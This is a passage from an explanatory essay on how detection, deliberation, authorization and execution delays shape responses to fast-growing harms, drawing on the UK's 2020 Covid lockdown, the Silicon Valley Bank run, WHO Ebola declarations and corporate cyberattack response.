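With one reading a day, going from a false alarm every 100 days to one every 1,000 days costs only 4.4 days. The reason is that the threshold affects the two quantities differently. To reach it by chance, the total needs a run of misleadingly high readings against the pull of the allowance, and the odds of such a run fall exponentially as the threshold rises. After a real change, the total climbs at a steady average pace, so the delay rises only in proportion to the threshold. The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms:

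average delay ≈ ln(readings between false alarms) / average evidence per reading

The evidence per reading measures how clearly a typical reading after the change differs from a normal one. It is 0.5 for an increase of one standard deviation, so each tenfold reduction in false alarms requires about 4.6 more readings.

Even the best test must trade faster detection against more false alarms. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), the mathematician Gary Lorden developed the first theory of the shortest achievable worst-case delay in 1971 and showed that the cumulative-sum test comes close to it when false alarms are rare. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off with an increase of a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see by eye. At one threshold, the test raised an alarm 60 readings after the change. At half that threshold,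 it would have detected the change much sooner but also given a false alarm long before the change.

Xie and colleagues note that 60 readings take two months to collect at one a day, but one second with a machine that takes 60 a second. Frequent readings are therefore an easy way to gain time, provided that each one brings new information. If successive readings resemble each other, chance runs become more common and cause more false alarms. In one of Bourazas's examples, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring readings cut the interval between false alarms from 200 readings to 38.

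### False alarms when the signal doubles

The log rule assumes that the increase stays the same size after it begins. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) derives the delay for a signal that grows exponentially. The evidence in a reading rises roughly with the square of the signal, so it quadruples each time the signal doubles. A stricter threshold therefore adds very little delay. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the time between false alarms.

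Under their formula, reducing false alarms from one every 100 readings to one every 1,000 raises the required evidence by half and lengthens the delay by about 0.3 doubling times. For the three-day disease, this is less than a day, during which the outbreak grows by about a fifth. The formula is an approximation for rare false alarms and assumes that random variation does not increase as the signal grows, which is too optimistic for case counts. Still, it suggests that monitors for fast-growing harms can use strict thresholds with little added delay.

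*Quickest Detection and Forecast of Pandemic Outbreaks* (2021) applied a related test to waves of COVID-19 and put the delay in recognizing exponential growth at a few days. This is only the statistical delay, and any reporting lag adds to it.

### Choosing an observable trigger

A playbook can take effect only once its trigger is observable. Even with prior approval to close its schools the instant the monitor fired, the city in the earlier example would not act until it had 2,180 infections, or 10,900 if four in five infections were hidden. An earlier trigger can reduce these numbers.

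Nobody can observe total infections directly, so a planner who wants to act before they reach a limit has to convert that limit into a figure that monitors report. Suppose the limit is 2,000 infections, the doubling time is three days, the lag is one week, and one infection in five is reported. The formula then gives a trigger of about 18 reported cases a day. If the response needs another week to take effect, the trigger has to be below 4 a day.

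Four extra cases would go unnoticed among 100 ordinary pneumonias. A trigger this low works only if it counts something otherwise rare, such as positive laboratory tests for the new virus or clusters of an unusual illness. Without such a signal, the planner has to accept either a higher limit or frequent false alarms.

### Whether earlier detection is worth its price

A day saved in detection is worth as much as a day saved later, so improvements can be compared by how much each day saved costs. Doubling a monitor's sensitivity detects the harm one doubling time earlier, which is three days for the fast disease and four weeks for the slow one. Each further gain of that size requires doubling the sensitivity again. Cutting the reporting lag by three days saves three days for either disease. Faster reporting is therefore likely to be the better investment for a fast harm, and greater sensitivity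 for a slow one.

Detecting a virus earlier in its spread can be expensive. According to *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System*, it would typically take three runs a week on a high-capacity sequencing machine to flag a virus that sheds like influenza before about 2% of people in the monitored areas have caught it. If detection depends on the total number of viral fragments found, flagging it before about 1% have caught it would take about six runs a week. The expense is easier to justify for a disease with no early symptoms, which doctors might miss for years.

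Better monitoring would have detected COVID-19 only slightly earlier. *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) estimates that routine testing of hospital patients in Wuhan would have found the virus at 2,300 cases instead of 3,400, or 0.4 weeks earlier. Chinese scientists had identified the virus by 7 January 2020, and the authorities locked down Wuhan on 23 January. Shortening those 16 days by a fifth would have gained about as much time as the hospital testing.

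More sensors can help when each covers a smaller area. Parag and colleagues suggest local monitoring because an outbreak begins in one place, although local data are scarcer. In a hypothetical country with 2,500 towns that each see four pneumonia cases a day, the national total of 10,000 varies by about 100, so a national monitor that gives one false alarm a year needs roughly 280 extra cases to detect an outbreak. Separate town monitors could each raise an alarm at 17 cases, 13 more than usual, with still only about one false alarm a year across the network. If cases double every three days, local monitoring finds the outbreak 13 days sooner while it stays in one town.

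The gain depends on raising the local thresholds. If the alarm in every town instead went off at 11 cases, just over three standard deviations above normal, the network would produce about seven false alarms a day. Investigators would have to check them all, so they might not reach a real outbreak for days. Real counts also vary with the season and the day of the week, which would add to the false alarms.

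Extra sensors help least when they draw on the same data. Ten dashboards that use the same week-old hospital reports can all raise the alarm about an outbreak a week late.

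## Deliberation: what waiting for evidence costs and gains

Once a monitor has raised an alarm, officials have to judge whether the threat is real. They can respond at once and risk acting on a false alarm, or wait for better evidence while the harm grows. When the harm grows fast, waiting can lead to greater losses on average than responding to an alarm that is probably false.

### Acting now or waiting one doubling time

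Suppose a hospital reports a dangerous new infection, but the laboratory result may be an error. If the infection is real, responding now will leave 100 units of damage, including the cost of the response itself. Waiting one doubling time for a definite answer will leave 200. If the result is an error, responding now wastes 15 units and waiting costs nothing. With p as the probability that the threat is real, the average losses are

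acting now = 100p + 15(1 − p)

waiting = 200p

Acting now is better when 15(1 − p) is less than 100p, so when p is above 15/115, or about 13%. If p is 20%, four in five responses would be needless, but the average loss would still be lower from acting (32 units) than from waiting (40 units).

For other cases, let A be the damage if officials act now, F the cost of a false alarm, w the length of the wait and D the doubling time. The wait multiplies the damage by 2^(w/D), so the threshold becomes

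p = F / (F + A × (2^(w/D) − 1))

The table keeps A at 100 and the wait at six days.

| Doubling time | Damage after the wait | Threshold if a false alarm costs 15 | Threshold if a false alarm costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 800 | 2% | 13% |
| 3 days | 400 | 5% | 25% |
| 6 days | 200 | 13% | 50% |
| 12 days | 141 | 27% | 71% |
| 24 days | 119 | 44% | 84% |

Officials who think a harm doubles every six days, when it actually doubles every three, will use a threshold of 13% instead of 5%. They will wait for more evidence about some threats that they should act on immediately. Near saturation, the error is in the opposite direction, and the formula overstates the harm that waiting adds.

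The example so far assumes that waiting settles the question, but real evidence is often ambiguous. Suppose the evidence after one doubling time is right only 80% of the time, and the truth becomes obvious one doubling time later, when the damage would be 400. Officials who wait will then miss one real threat in five until the damage has doubled again, and will still respond needlessly to one false report in five. The threshold for acting immediately falls from 13% to 8%, or to 5% if the first wait reveals nothing. Poor evidence is a good reason to wait only if better evidence will arrive soon.

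Officials can also take a milder measure while they wait. Suppose it causes a loss of 5 units if the threat is false and halves the growth rate if the threat is real, so that the damage reaches 141 instead of 200. If a definite answer arrives after one doubling time, this option has the lowest average loss when p is between about 8% and 20%. Below that range it is better to do nothing yet, and above it to respond in full.

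### Underestimating exponential growth

Anyone deciding whether to wait for evidence has to estimate the damage that will have occurred by the end of the wait, and intuitive estimates are usually far too low. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people exponentially growing series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to continue the series intuitively. Often two-thirds of the participants gave an answer below a tenth of the correct value. Instructions about exponential growth did not improve the answers.

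Americans made a similar mistake about COVID-19 in March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies from that month. In the first, participants estimated the total number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

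The other two studies tested whether people could do better with help. In one, half the participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates were still too flat, but less so than the other half's, and they supported social distancing more.

In the last study, participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time of three days, then forecast the number 15 days ahead, after five doublings, or a 32-fold rise. Half gave a single forecast, while the others worked up to theirs in three-day steps. The stepwise group's final estimates were 173% higher, and this group also showed more support for social distancing and a lockdown.

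Lammers and colleagues suggested that instruction worked here, after failing in earlier research, because the virus was a personal threat that people saw in the news every day. Their tasks may also have been easier, since a participant who knows the doubling time and works in steps of that length only has to double a number five times. The result is still encouraging for anyone who briefs a minister, because it is easy to present a forecast in steps of one doubling time. However, the studies measured the opinions of members of the public, not the decisions of people in office.

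Education does not remove the bias. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and Exponential Growth*, asked highly educated people who knew about the bias how much harm slower growth would prevent. The participants vastly underestimated the amount, though less so when the question used doubling times. Over 30 days, a harm that doubles every three days grows 1,024-fold and one that doubles every six days grows 32-fold, so halving the growth rate prevents 97% of the final total.

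### What British advisers knew in March 2020

The British government's scientific advisers knew how to do this arithmetic, but they had the wrong doubling time and were late to treat the epidemic as urgent.

Early in 2020, advisers in all four UK nations learned that the Covid-19 virus was causing much more serious illness in China than official reports showed, and that it had spread abroad. The four governments knew that up to 80% of the population would catch it in a reasonable worst case. Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in her November 2025 statement, *Module 2 Report*, that these warnings should have sped up the response, and called February 2020 "a lost month".

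At first the government tried to slow the virus without stopping it. Casella's bound implies that this strategy could not have worked with figures that old. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says that by 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated and that the strategy could overwhelm the hospitals.

That weekend, officials in Downing Street drew charts on whiteboards, one of which projected more than 100,000 deaths "in corridors" if the virus spread without restrictions. On 15 March Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, messaged Boris Johnson that Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, supported a "Plan B". According to the Saudi Gazette, the plan meant doing whatever would keep the health service from collapsing and give it time to expand.

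On 16 March the government advised people with symptoms to isolate, their households to stay at home with them, and everyone to reduce social contact. These measures were voluntary.

Two days later, the chief medical officer sent Johnson a paper called "Protecting London", which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) summarized in an exhibit. The paper projected that the capital's intensive-care units would be full in 15 days, assuming that numbers doubled every five to six days. London had 800 beds, and COVID-19 patients occupied more than 100, so about three more doublings would fill the rest.

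With a doubling time of three days, the beds would have been full in nine. Because patients reached hospital ten days after infection, most of the people who would fill those beds had already caught the virus. On that estimate, even a same-day lockdown would have been too late to keep London within its normal capacity. According to the paper, the situation was uncertain, and the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) would probably understand it better later.

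The five-to-six-day estimate came from Wuhan data, according to The National, although members of the public had already noticed that official British figures implied a doubling time of about three days. It is unclear how quickly the advisers changed their minds. Vallance told the Inquiry that SAGE had called for strict action from 16 March, but the blog julesandjames (2023) compared his evidence with documents from the time and found nothing to support this. The London paper still used the slower doubling time on 18 March, which fits the blog's account.

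The last week before the lockdown was authorization delay if SAGE had already recommended strict action, and still deliberation delay if it had not. DHSC and SAGE's *Discussion on London lockdown* records that SAGE discussed a possible London lockdown on 18 March, after the Cabinet Office had asked for advice on measures up to and including one. Also on 18 March, the government decided to close schools, which shut on 20 March along with pubs and restaurants.

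The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* quotes a warning written on 22 March that London's shopping areas had been busy that weekend and that people were not following the advice. The next evening Johnson announced the lockdown on television to an audience of 27 million. By then, according to Christina Pagel's *We are learning the wrong lessons from lockdown*, English hospitals were admitting more than 1,000 COVID-19 patients a day, and that number had been doubling every four days.

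Ten days had passed since 13 March. Infections could have risen tenfold in that time if nothing had slowed them, but the advice of 16 March and people's own caution kept the rise smaller.

### How many deaths an earlier lockdown would have avoided

In its report of 20 November 2025, the Inquiry found that the lockdown should have started a week earlier and estimated that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. The estimate matches a result in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021), by Knock, Whittles and colleagues at Imperial College London. They modelled the epidemic in each of England's seven health-service regions, with separate groups for different ages and for care homes. They fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, virus tests and antibody surveys, then reran it with different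 lockdown dates.

| Start of lockdown | Deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | — |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

In this model, waiting a week multiplied deaths by 1.9, close to the doubling in the worked example. With a three-day doubling time, the factor would have been five. The spread of infections had probably begun to slow by 16 March, so a week of growth added less than it would have earlier in the month.

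The timing of the lockdown mattered most where the epidemic was youngest. A further week's delay would have raised deaths by 248% in the North East and Yorkshire, but by 117% in London, where the virus had arrived about two weeks earlier. Moving the start of the lockdown by a week would also have affected deaths much more than moving the end by a week. Lifting it two weeks later would have prevented only about 8,300 deaths by December.

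The effect was even larger in a second model, from *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*. Starting both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier reduced cases by 74% and deaths by 34,000. Full lockdown could then have ended after 35 days instead of 69. If so, acting earlier would also have made the response cheaper, and the act-or-wait calculation above doesn't include that saving.

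The statisticians Wood and Wit (2021) made the most detailed objection in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, which rebuilt an earlier version of the Imperial model. In the original, the transmission rate could change direction only at 12 chosen dates, mostly those of government announcements. They replaced this with a smooth curve whose shape depended more on the data, and corrected the assumed times from infection to symptoms and from symptoms to hospital. In their version, infections were probably already falling some days before the lockdown. They concluded that there was "no sound basis" for using the model to estimate deaths under other lockdown dates.

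They also listed processes that the model left out, including infections caught in hospital and the effect of the seasons. Such omissions may do little harm when a model describes what happened, but they can matter a great deal when it predicts what would have happened under a different policy.

Sweden offers some support for this view. Simon Wood estimated that infections in Sweden, which had no lockdown, began to fall only a day or two after those in the UK. But Sweden took other measures, and a comparison of two countries cannot separate the effects of those measures from differences in how people live.

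Defenders of the lockdown have cited rising hospital admissions and a sharp drop in people's daily contacts after it began, but neither shows that infections were still rising beforehand. Patients admitted on 23 March had mostly caught the virus around 13 March, so admissions could have been rising that day even if infections were falling. The drop in contacts, found in surveys by the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), was a further fall after the lockdown and does not show whether infections were rising before it. A better argument is that other British studies, cited by Knock and colleagues, also found that only national lockdowns reliably brought the reproduction number below 1.

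If Wood and Wit are right, the Inquiry's figure may well overstate the lockdown's effect. But their result also implies that the milder measures worked better than the Imperial model suggests, which strengthens the case for introducing them sooner. Hallett similarly argued that imposing the 16 March restrictions earlier might have shortened the lockdown or conceivably made it unnecessary. Both sides' results therefore suggest that earlier action would have saved many lives, though they disagree about which action was needed.

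Other critics object to how confidently the Inquiry presented the number. The medical researchers Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused it of treating speculative modelling as historical fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They have a point about the wording. The report says that modelling "has established" the reduction, in a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025), although the model's interval runs from about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths. Hallett was more careful in her statement, where she said that the evidence "suggests" it.

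The estimate also covers only the first wave. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry did not say fewer people would have died over the whole pandemic. Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown could have left more people susceptible and led to a larger second wave, unless the autumn restrictions had also come earlier. But vaccination began in December 2020, so some people who avoided infection in the spring would have been vaccinated before they were next exposed to the virus.

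Nobody had these estimates in March 2020. In Prospect's *Would an earlier lockdown have halved the death toll*, Neil Ferguson, a member of the Imperial team, stressed that his own figures for avoidable deaths had the benefit of hindsight. The lack of estimates matters for judging the people involved, but less for deciding how to respond next time. Even if infections were falling by 23 March, ministers could not have known, and the figures they had were still rising fast. The Inquiry rejected the criticism that ministers were wrong to lock down.

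### What slower decisions gain

Some decisions that month were too quick. According to *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*, a briefing from the children's rights group CRAE, the Inquiry contrasted how carefully the government considered a London lockdown with its comparatively hasty decision to close schools, despite limited evidence that closures would affect infections. Officials could have foreseen that staying at home would expose some children to harm. The former cabinet minister Michael Gove told the Inquiry that the government had not paid enough attention to the effect on children.

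More time might have exposed such harms, which could be large. Wood and Wit compared the roughly 3 million years of life that the UK would have lost to a barely restrained epidemic with at least 9 million that they attributed to the health effects of the 2008 economic crisis. They also cited a UNICEF estimate of about 150,000 extra child deaths in India from measures to contain the virus. These estimates are evidence that a response can do serious damage, but not that Britain's lockdown did more harm than good. An uncontrolled epidemic would also have hurt the economy, and Wood and Wit described the loss of life from the lockdown only as a risk.

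Deliberation can also catch errors that make a response too slow. A closer look at the British case data in early March might have shown that the doubling time taken from Wuhan was too long. Spending an afternoon on that check would probably have saved far more time than it took.

Waiting helps most when officials cannot undo the response. They can reopen a school the day after a test comes back negative, even though the missed lessons are lost, but they cannot restore a slaughtered herd. If a needless response does 90 units of harm instead of 15, the threshold in the original example rises from 13% to 47%.

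Frequent false alarms may also weaken public compliance. If every alarm had a 13% chance of being real, officials who acted on all of them would order nearly seven needless responses for each necessary one. After the third or fourth, many people might stop complying. Clear rules help to keep their consent, and consultation may too. Using existing health laws allowed the British government to act quickly, but Hallett found that it also reduced parliamentary scrutiny and confused the public. The rules were often too complex for the police to enforce.

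But more time and evidence do not necessarily produce better decisions. In the autumn of 2020, the four governments had more tests, better data and ample warning of a second wave, yet England introduced weak restrictions and had to lock down again on 5 November. The Inquiry thought that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have avoided this. According to East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the Inquiry advises governments in future epidemics to intervene earlier and harder than might seem ideal, and to work out the effects of each measure before using it. Governments could work out many of these effects when no threat is growing.

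Broad agreement among ministers can also take time. The Welsh cabinet made most of its decisions by consensus, while in Scotland the first minister and a small group around her decided, often without other ministers and advisers. That autumn Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a national lockdown, while Wales acted too late to reduce transmission much. The comparison is weak evidence against consensus, because the British government largely bypassed its cabinet and also acted late. The Welsh delay was not due to a lack of advice, since the government was told on 5 October that it needed further restrictions and began its two-week "firebreak" on 23 October.

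## Authorization: who may order a response and how long permission takes

In the imagined city, cases doubled in the four days between the advisers' recommendation to close the schools and the governor's signature. That wait was purely authorization, because nobody learned anything new about the virus during it. Authorization is harder to separate from deliberation when the person giving permission wants to review the evidence again, as ministers often do.

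### Where the time goes

In the escalation step, a request for permission must go up to someone who can grant it, and each manager on the way may hold it back or soften it. If a committee decides, someone must then convene it. Lawyers must check whether the facts meet the legal test for using the power. Often several people or bodies must consent, and some of those people will be asleep or away.

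How long permission takes depends on how many people must consent and whether they are asked in turn or all at once. Suppose three officials must sign, and each takes four hours on average to read the papers and reply. If the papers pass from one official to the next, permission takes 12 hours on average. If all three receive them at once, permission takes as long as the slowest reply. That averages 7.3 hours if reply times follow an exponential distribution, in which most replies are quick and a few are very slow. With five officials, the averages are 20 hours in turn and 9.1 hours all at once.

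An office that works from nine to five on weekdays is open only 40 of the week's 168 hours. A request that arrives at a random moment waits about 15 hours on average for someone to be there, mostly because of the weekend. In 15 hours, COVID-19 cases doubling every three days grow by about 16%, while the Code Red worm could double 24 times. Attackers can also choose when to strike, and a request that arrives at five on a Friday evening waits 64 hours.

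### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which held the deposits of many American technology start-ups, collapsed within two days of bad news. On 8 March 2023, it announced that it had raised $500 million from an investor and planned to sell another $1.75 billion of shares, according to Axios' *Timeline* (2023). Earlier that day, Silvergate, a bank popular with cryptocurrency firms, had announced that it was shutting down.

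Silicon Valley Bank's shares fell 30% when the stock market opened on Thursday 9 March, and 60% over the whole day. Start-up investors urged the companies they had funded and their followers on social media to withdraw their money, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The bank's chief executive tried to calm them on a conference call.

Withdrawals sped up late that morning, California time. Silicon Valley Bank then asked the San Francisco Federal Home Loan Bank, part of a government-sponsored network of lenders, for $20 billion. Fox Business' *How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed* describes that system as one that "wasn't built for speed". By the close of business, customers had tried to withdraw $42 billion and the bank had a negative cash balance of $958 million, according to regulatory documents cited by Fortune (2023).

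Coinspeaker's *SVB Customers Tried to Withdraw All of Bank's Deposits in Final Days* (2023) reports that the bank expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday 10 March. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave Congress that figure later that month. The two days' requests together came to about four-fifths of the bank's deposits, so the run had almost reached saturation.

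Officials authorized the closure of Silicon Valley Bank quickly. On Thursday the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, feared that the bank would not last the weekend and decided to move it into receivership, according to Rappler. On Friday morning California's bank regulator closed it and put the FDIC in charge. This ended the run on the bank, but customers with large deposits did not know how much of their money they would get back, which gave depositors at similar banks a reason to withdraw theirs.

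Guaranteeing all the deposits needed more approvals. The FDIC normally covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and it must wind up a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. The Federal Deposit Insurance Act allows an exception if following this rule would seriously endanger the economy or financial system. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president.

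Everyone whose approval was needed agreed over the weekend. At about 6:37 pm in Washington on Sunday 12 March, the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that customers of two failed banks, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, would have access to all their money on Monday. This was a little over two days after Silicon Valley Bank closed and about three days after withdrawals sped up. Officials spent some of that time deciding whether a guarantee was justified, under heavy pressure from California's technology industry.

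The delay did less harm than its length suggests because large transfers between American banks mostly stop for the weekend, so worried depositors at other banks could do little before Monday. If Silicon Valley Bank had failed on a Tuesday morning, those depositors would have had two working days to withdraw their money while the same approvals went through.

### The Ebola declaration of 2014

The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a public health emergency of international concern under the International Health Regulations, a treaty on the international spread of disease. An emergency committee of experts advises on the decision. In 2014, this formal procedure took only three days, but months passed before it began.

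The Ebola outbreak began in Guinea in December 2013. On 5 August 2014, the WHO announced that the committee would meet for two days, starting the next day, according to Scoop's *Ebola* (2014). The committee agreed unanimously that the outbreak met the conditions for an emergency, and the director-general declared one on 8 August. By 4 August, countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths, according to the WHO statement in ReliefWeb's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak an international emergency*.

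The independent Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration. In an earlier report, the panel said it was still unclear why warnings from about May to July had not led to an adequate response. *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (Medical Xpress, 2015) says the declaration came almost five months after the outbreak had taken hold.

Most of this delay came before anyone convened the committee. If cases doubled once a month, they would grow by 7% during three days of meetings and quadruple during a two-month wait to call the meeting.

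The director-general already had the power to call the committee, so a lack of legal authority does not explain the wait. The panel noted that a declaration can bring conflict with governments, and that this one needed "independent and courageous decision-making", which the panel found absent in the early months. It also recommended that the WHO's representatives in each country have the full support of their superiors if a government challenges them. This suggests that some warnings met resistance as they moved up the organization.

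The regulations also offered no alert short of a full emergency. The panel's chair told CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, that waiting for the final decision meant "you're too far in by then". The panel proposed an intermediate level of alert and a $100 million contingency fund that would let the WHO begin work without first raising money.

The number of approvals required is therefore a poor guide to how long permission will take. The American guarantee needed approval from two boards and a Treasury secretary, as well as consultation with a president, and it took a weekend. The Ebola declaration depended mainly on one official's willingness to start the process.

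### What the amended regulations changed

Member states adopted amendments to the regulations in June 2024. According to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, the amendments became binding on 19 September 2025, except on the United States and a few other countries that rejected them.

A draft of the amendments had included an intermediate "early action alert" for events short of an emergency, according to Devex, but member states rejected it. An earlier review committee had doubted that such an alert would make inactive governments follow the WHO's advice. Instead, the final amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies.

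The marked-up text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision authorising Member States* (2024) shows that the steps before a declaration remained almost the same. The director-general must consult the affected countries. If they agree that there is an emergency, the director-general asks the committee what measures to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the decision itself goes through the committee procedure, so a government that objects can delay a declaration but cannot veto it.

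Early on Sunday 17 May 2026, the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, used this procedure to declare an emergency before the committee had met. The Bundibugyo outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had just spread to Uganda, which had two confirmed cases, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Tedros consulted both countries' health ministers before the declaration. He said in a WHO briefing (2026) that no director-general had previously declared an emergency before convening the committee. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the declaration. It issued formal recommendations on 22 May, but the declaration had already included detailed advice.

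In *A Lesson Not Learned* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Reza Khabook credits the declaration's speed to lessons from COVID-19 that member states had tried to write into the amendments. But the paragraph Tedros relied on had changed only in wording, so an earlier director-general could probably have done the same. The director-general's willingness to use the power had changed more.

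Acting before the committee met saved about two days. Confirmed cases were then doubling every seven to eight days, so two days of growth would have increased them by about 20%. The two days saved could not make up for the time the virus had spread undetected. By 24 November, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had reported over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). Fighting in the affected area hindered the response, and there was no approved vaccine or treatment for the virus when the emergency began.

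A WHO declaration also gives nobody the power to isolate a patient or close a market. Governments need not follow the WHO's recommendations, and some acted against them. The WHO had asked countries not to restrict travel, but within days the United States barred travellers from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, as Khabook describes. A response can therefore get international permission quickly and still lack local permission, money or security.

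### A company under attack

Companies under attack by hackers have far less time to get permission to respond. A common attack begins on one employee's computer. The attacker searches it for passwords or other credentials that give access to more machines, and eventually looks for an administrator's credentials, which can give access to the whole network.

Criminal attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine they broke into to another, according to the security vendor CrowdStrike (2026). The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls this interval the breakout time and reports that attackers were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its figures cover only those it observed, so they may not represent every company's experience.

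An attacker who reaches a second machine doubles the number of compromised machines, but the damage doesn't have to keep doubling steadily after that. An attacker who finds an administrator's credentials can encrypt files across the network at once, so a company's time to respond may run out suddenly, long before most of its machines show any sign of trouble.

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, describes the usual response to an attack in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, September 2026). Security software raises an alert. An analyst in the security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, checks whether the alert is a false alarm and, if not, declares an incident. Others in the company then review the incident and decide what to do. Someone disconnects the infected machines and locks the stolen accounts only after that decision.

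The whole chain can take days. In many companies the security team does not control the last step, so it has to persuade other departments to disconnect machines or lock accounts that employees are using. Hutchins says that attackers often encrypt the network after the company declares a critical incident but before this work starts.

Hutchins therefore argues that the 29-minute limit applies to the whole chain, not just to the analysts. If containment alone takes 30 minutes, an average attacker gets away even from a team that recognizes the attack in a millisecond. Buying faster detection then doesn't help until the company also shortens the later steps. Because 29 minutes is an average, even a total response time that short would be too slow for many attackers.

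The available time may still be shrinking. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports the company's finding that AI has cut the time attackers need to find credentials, move between machines and copy out data from days to minutes. Hutchins doubts that AI explains the faster attacks, but a company needs quick permission whatever the cause, and 27 seconds is too short to ask a manager.

### What consents protect against

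A second reviewer can catch the first one's errors. Suppose two reviewers judge independently, and each approves a response to 20% of false alarms and rejects a response to 10% of real threats. If both must approve, only 4% of false alarms will lead to a response, but so will only 81% of real threats, down from 90% with one reviewer. A second reviewer who relies on the first one's briefing adds delay and catches few errors.

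Requiring consent from several parties also makes a power harder to abuse. The guarantee of March 2023 protected wealthy depositors whose industry was lobbying for it, so there was good reason to require two separate boards and an elected president's involvement. Consulting affected countries before an international declaration serves a similar purpose, because the declaration can reduce their trade and travel.

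Other approvals mainly protect people from blame. An analyst who disconnects a company's sales system over a false alarm may be blamed for the lost sales. If the analyst asks a manager first, the two share the responsibility. Hutchins notes that defenders, unlike attackers, must consider service interruptions, false alarms and legal compliance.

People can most easily approve a response in advance when the decision depends on the type of event rather than its details. Hutchins recommends that alerts for stolen credentials, which are rarely false, automatically disconnect the machine and lock the account. Managers can approve this once, and a mistake does little harm because the company can reconnect the machine a few minutes later. If the rule also states that an analyst who follows it will not be blamed, nobody has to ask for protection during an attack. A pre-authorized playbook is the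 general form of this kind of rule.

Donors can also approve spending in advance. The WHO now has a contingency fund, from which Tedros had approved $3.9 million for the Ebola response by 20 May 2026.

Deposit insurance is also a form of approval given in advance. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank with less than $250,000 had little reason to run, because federal law already guaranteed their deposits. Most of the bank's deposits were above that limit and were not covered until the March guarantee. Congress could have insured all deposits beforehand, but that was harder to approve because large depositors would then have had little reason to avoid reckless banks, which could have made failures more likely.

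If a mistake can be reversed, the review can come after the action instead of before it. The emergency committee, for example, met two days after Tedros declared the emergency. If it had disagreed, Tedros could have ended the emergency, though he could not have undone the travel bans.

Decisions that are irreversible or open to abuse may still need several people to examine each case. Institutions can at least decide in advance who votes in an absent member's place and how to reach everyone outside working hours.

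## Execution: from the order to its effect

After the governor of the imagined city signed the order to close schools, growth took eight days to slow, and cases rose from 320 to 1,280. Suppose officials spent the first two days instructing head teachers and finding childcare for nurses' children. The last schools took another day to close, so the order reached most children on the third day. Growth then continued for five more days because children who had already caught the virus were still falling ill and infecting their families.

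An execution delay usually has three parts: mobilizing people and supplies, reaching enough of the affected population, and waiting for the measure to work. Money, staff and practice can shorten the first two. The third often depends on biology. If every school had closed the minute the governor signed, cases would still have grown for five days, to about 760, more than the 640 the hospitals can handle. British cases kept growing for nine days after 13 March 2020, and most of that time was a lag of this kind. Vaccines also have a lag, since the body needs a week or two to build up protection.

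Officials can sometimes choose a measure that takes effect sooner. A deposit guarantee can stop a bank run as soon as depositors believe it, and disconnecting an infected computer immediately stops it from infecting others.

### Mobilizing people and supplies

The 7-1-7 records show how long mobilization takes in real outbreaks. The seven-day target for early response covers seven steps: starting an investigation, assessing the risk, confirming the cause in a laboratory, treating patients safely, starting countermeasures in affected communities, informing the public, and setting up coordination. The table shows how many events met each target in the five countries that Bochner and colleagues studied and in Thailand. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* provides the Thai figures.

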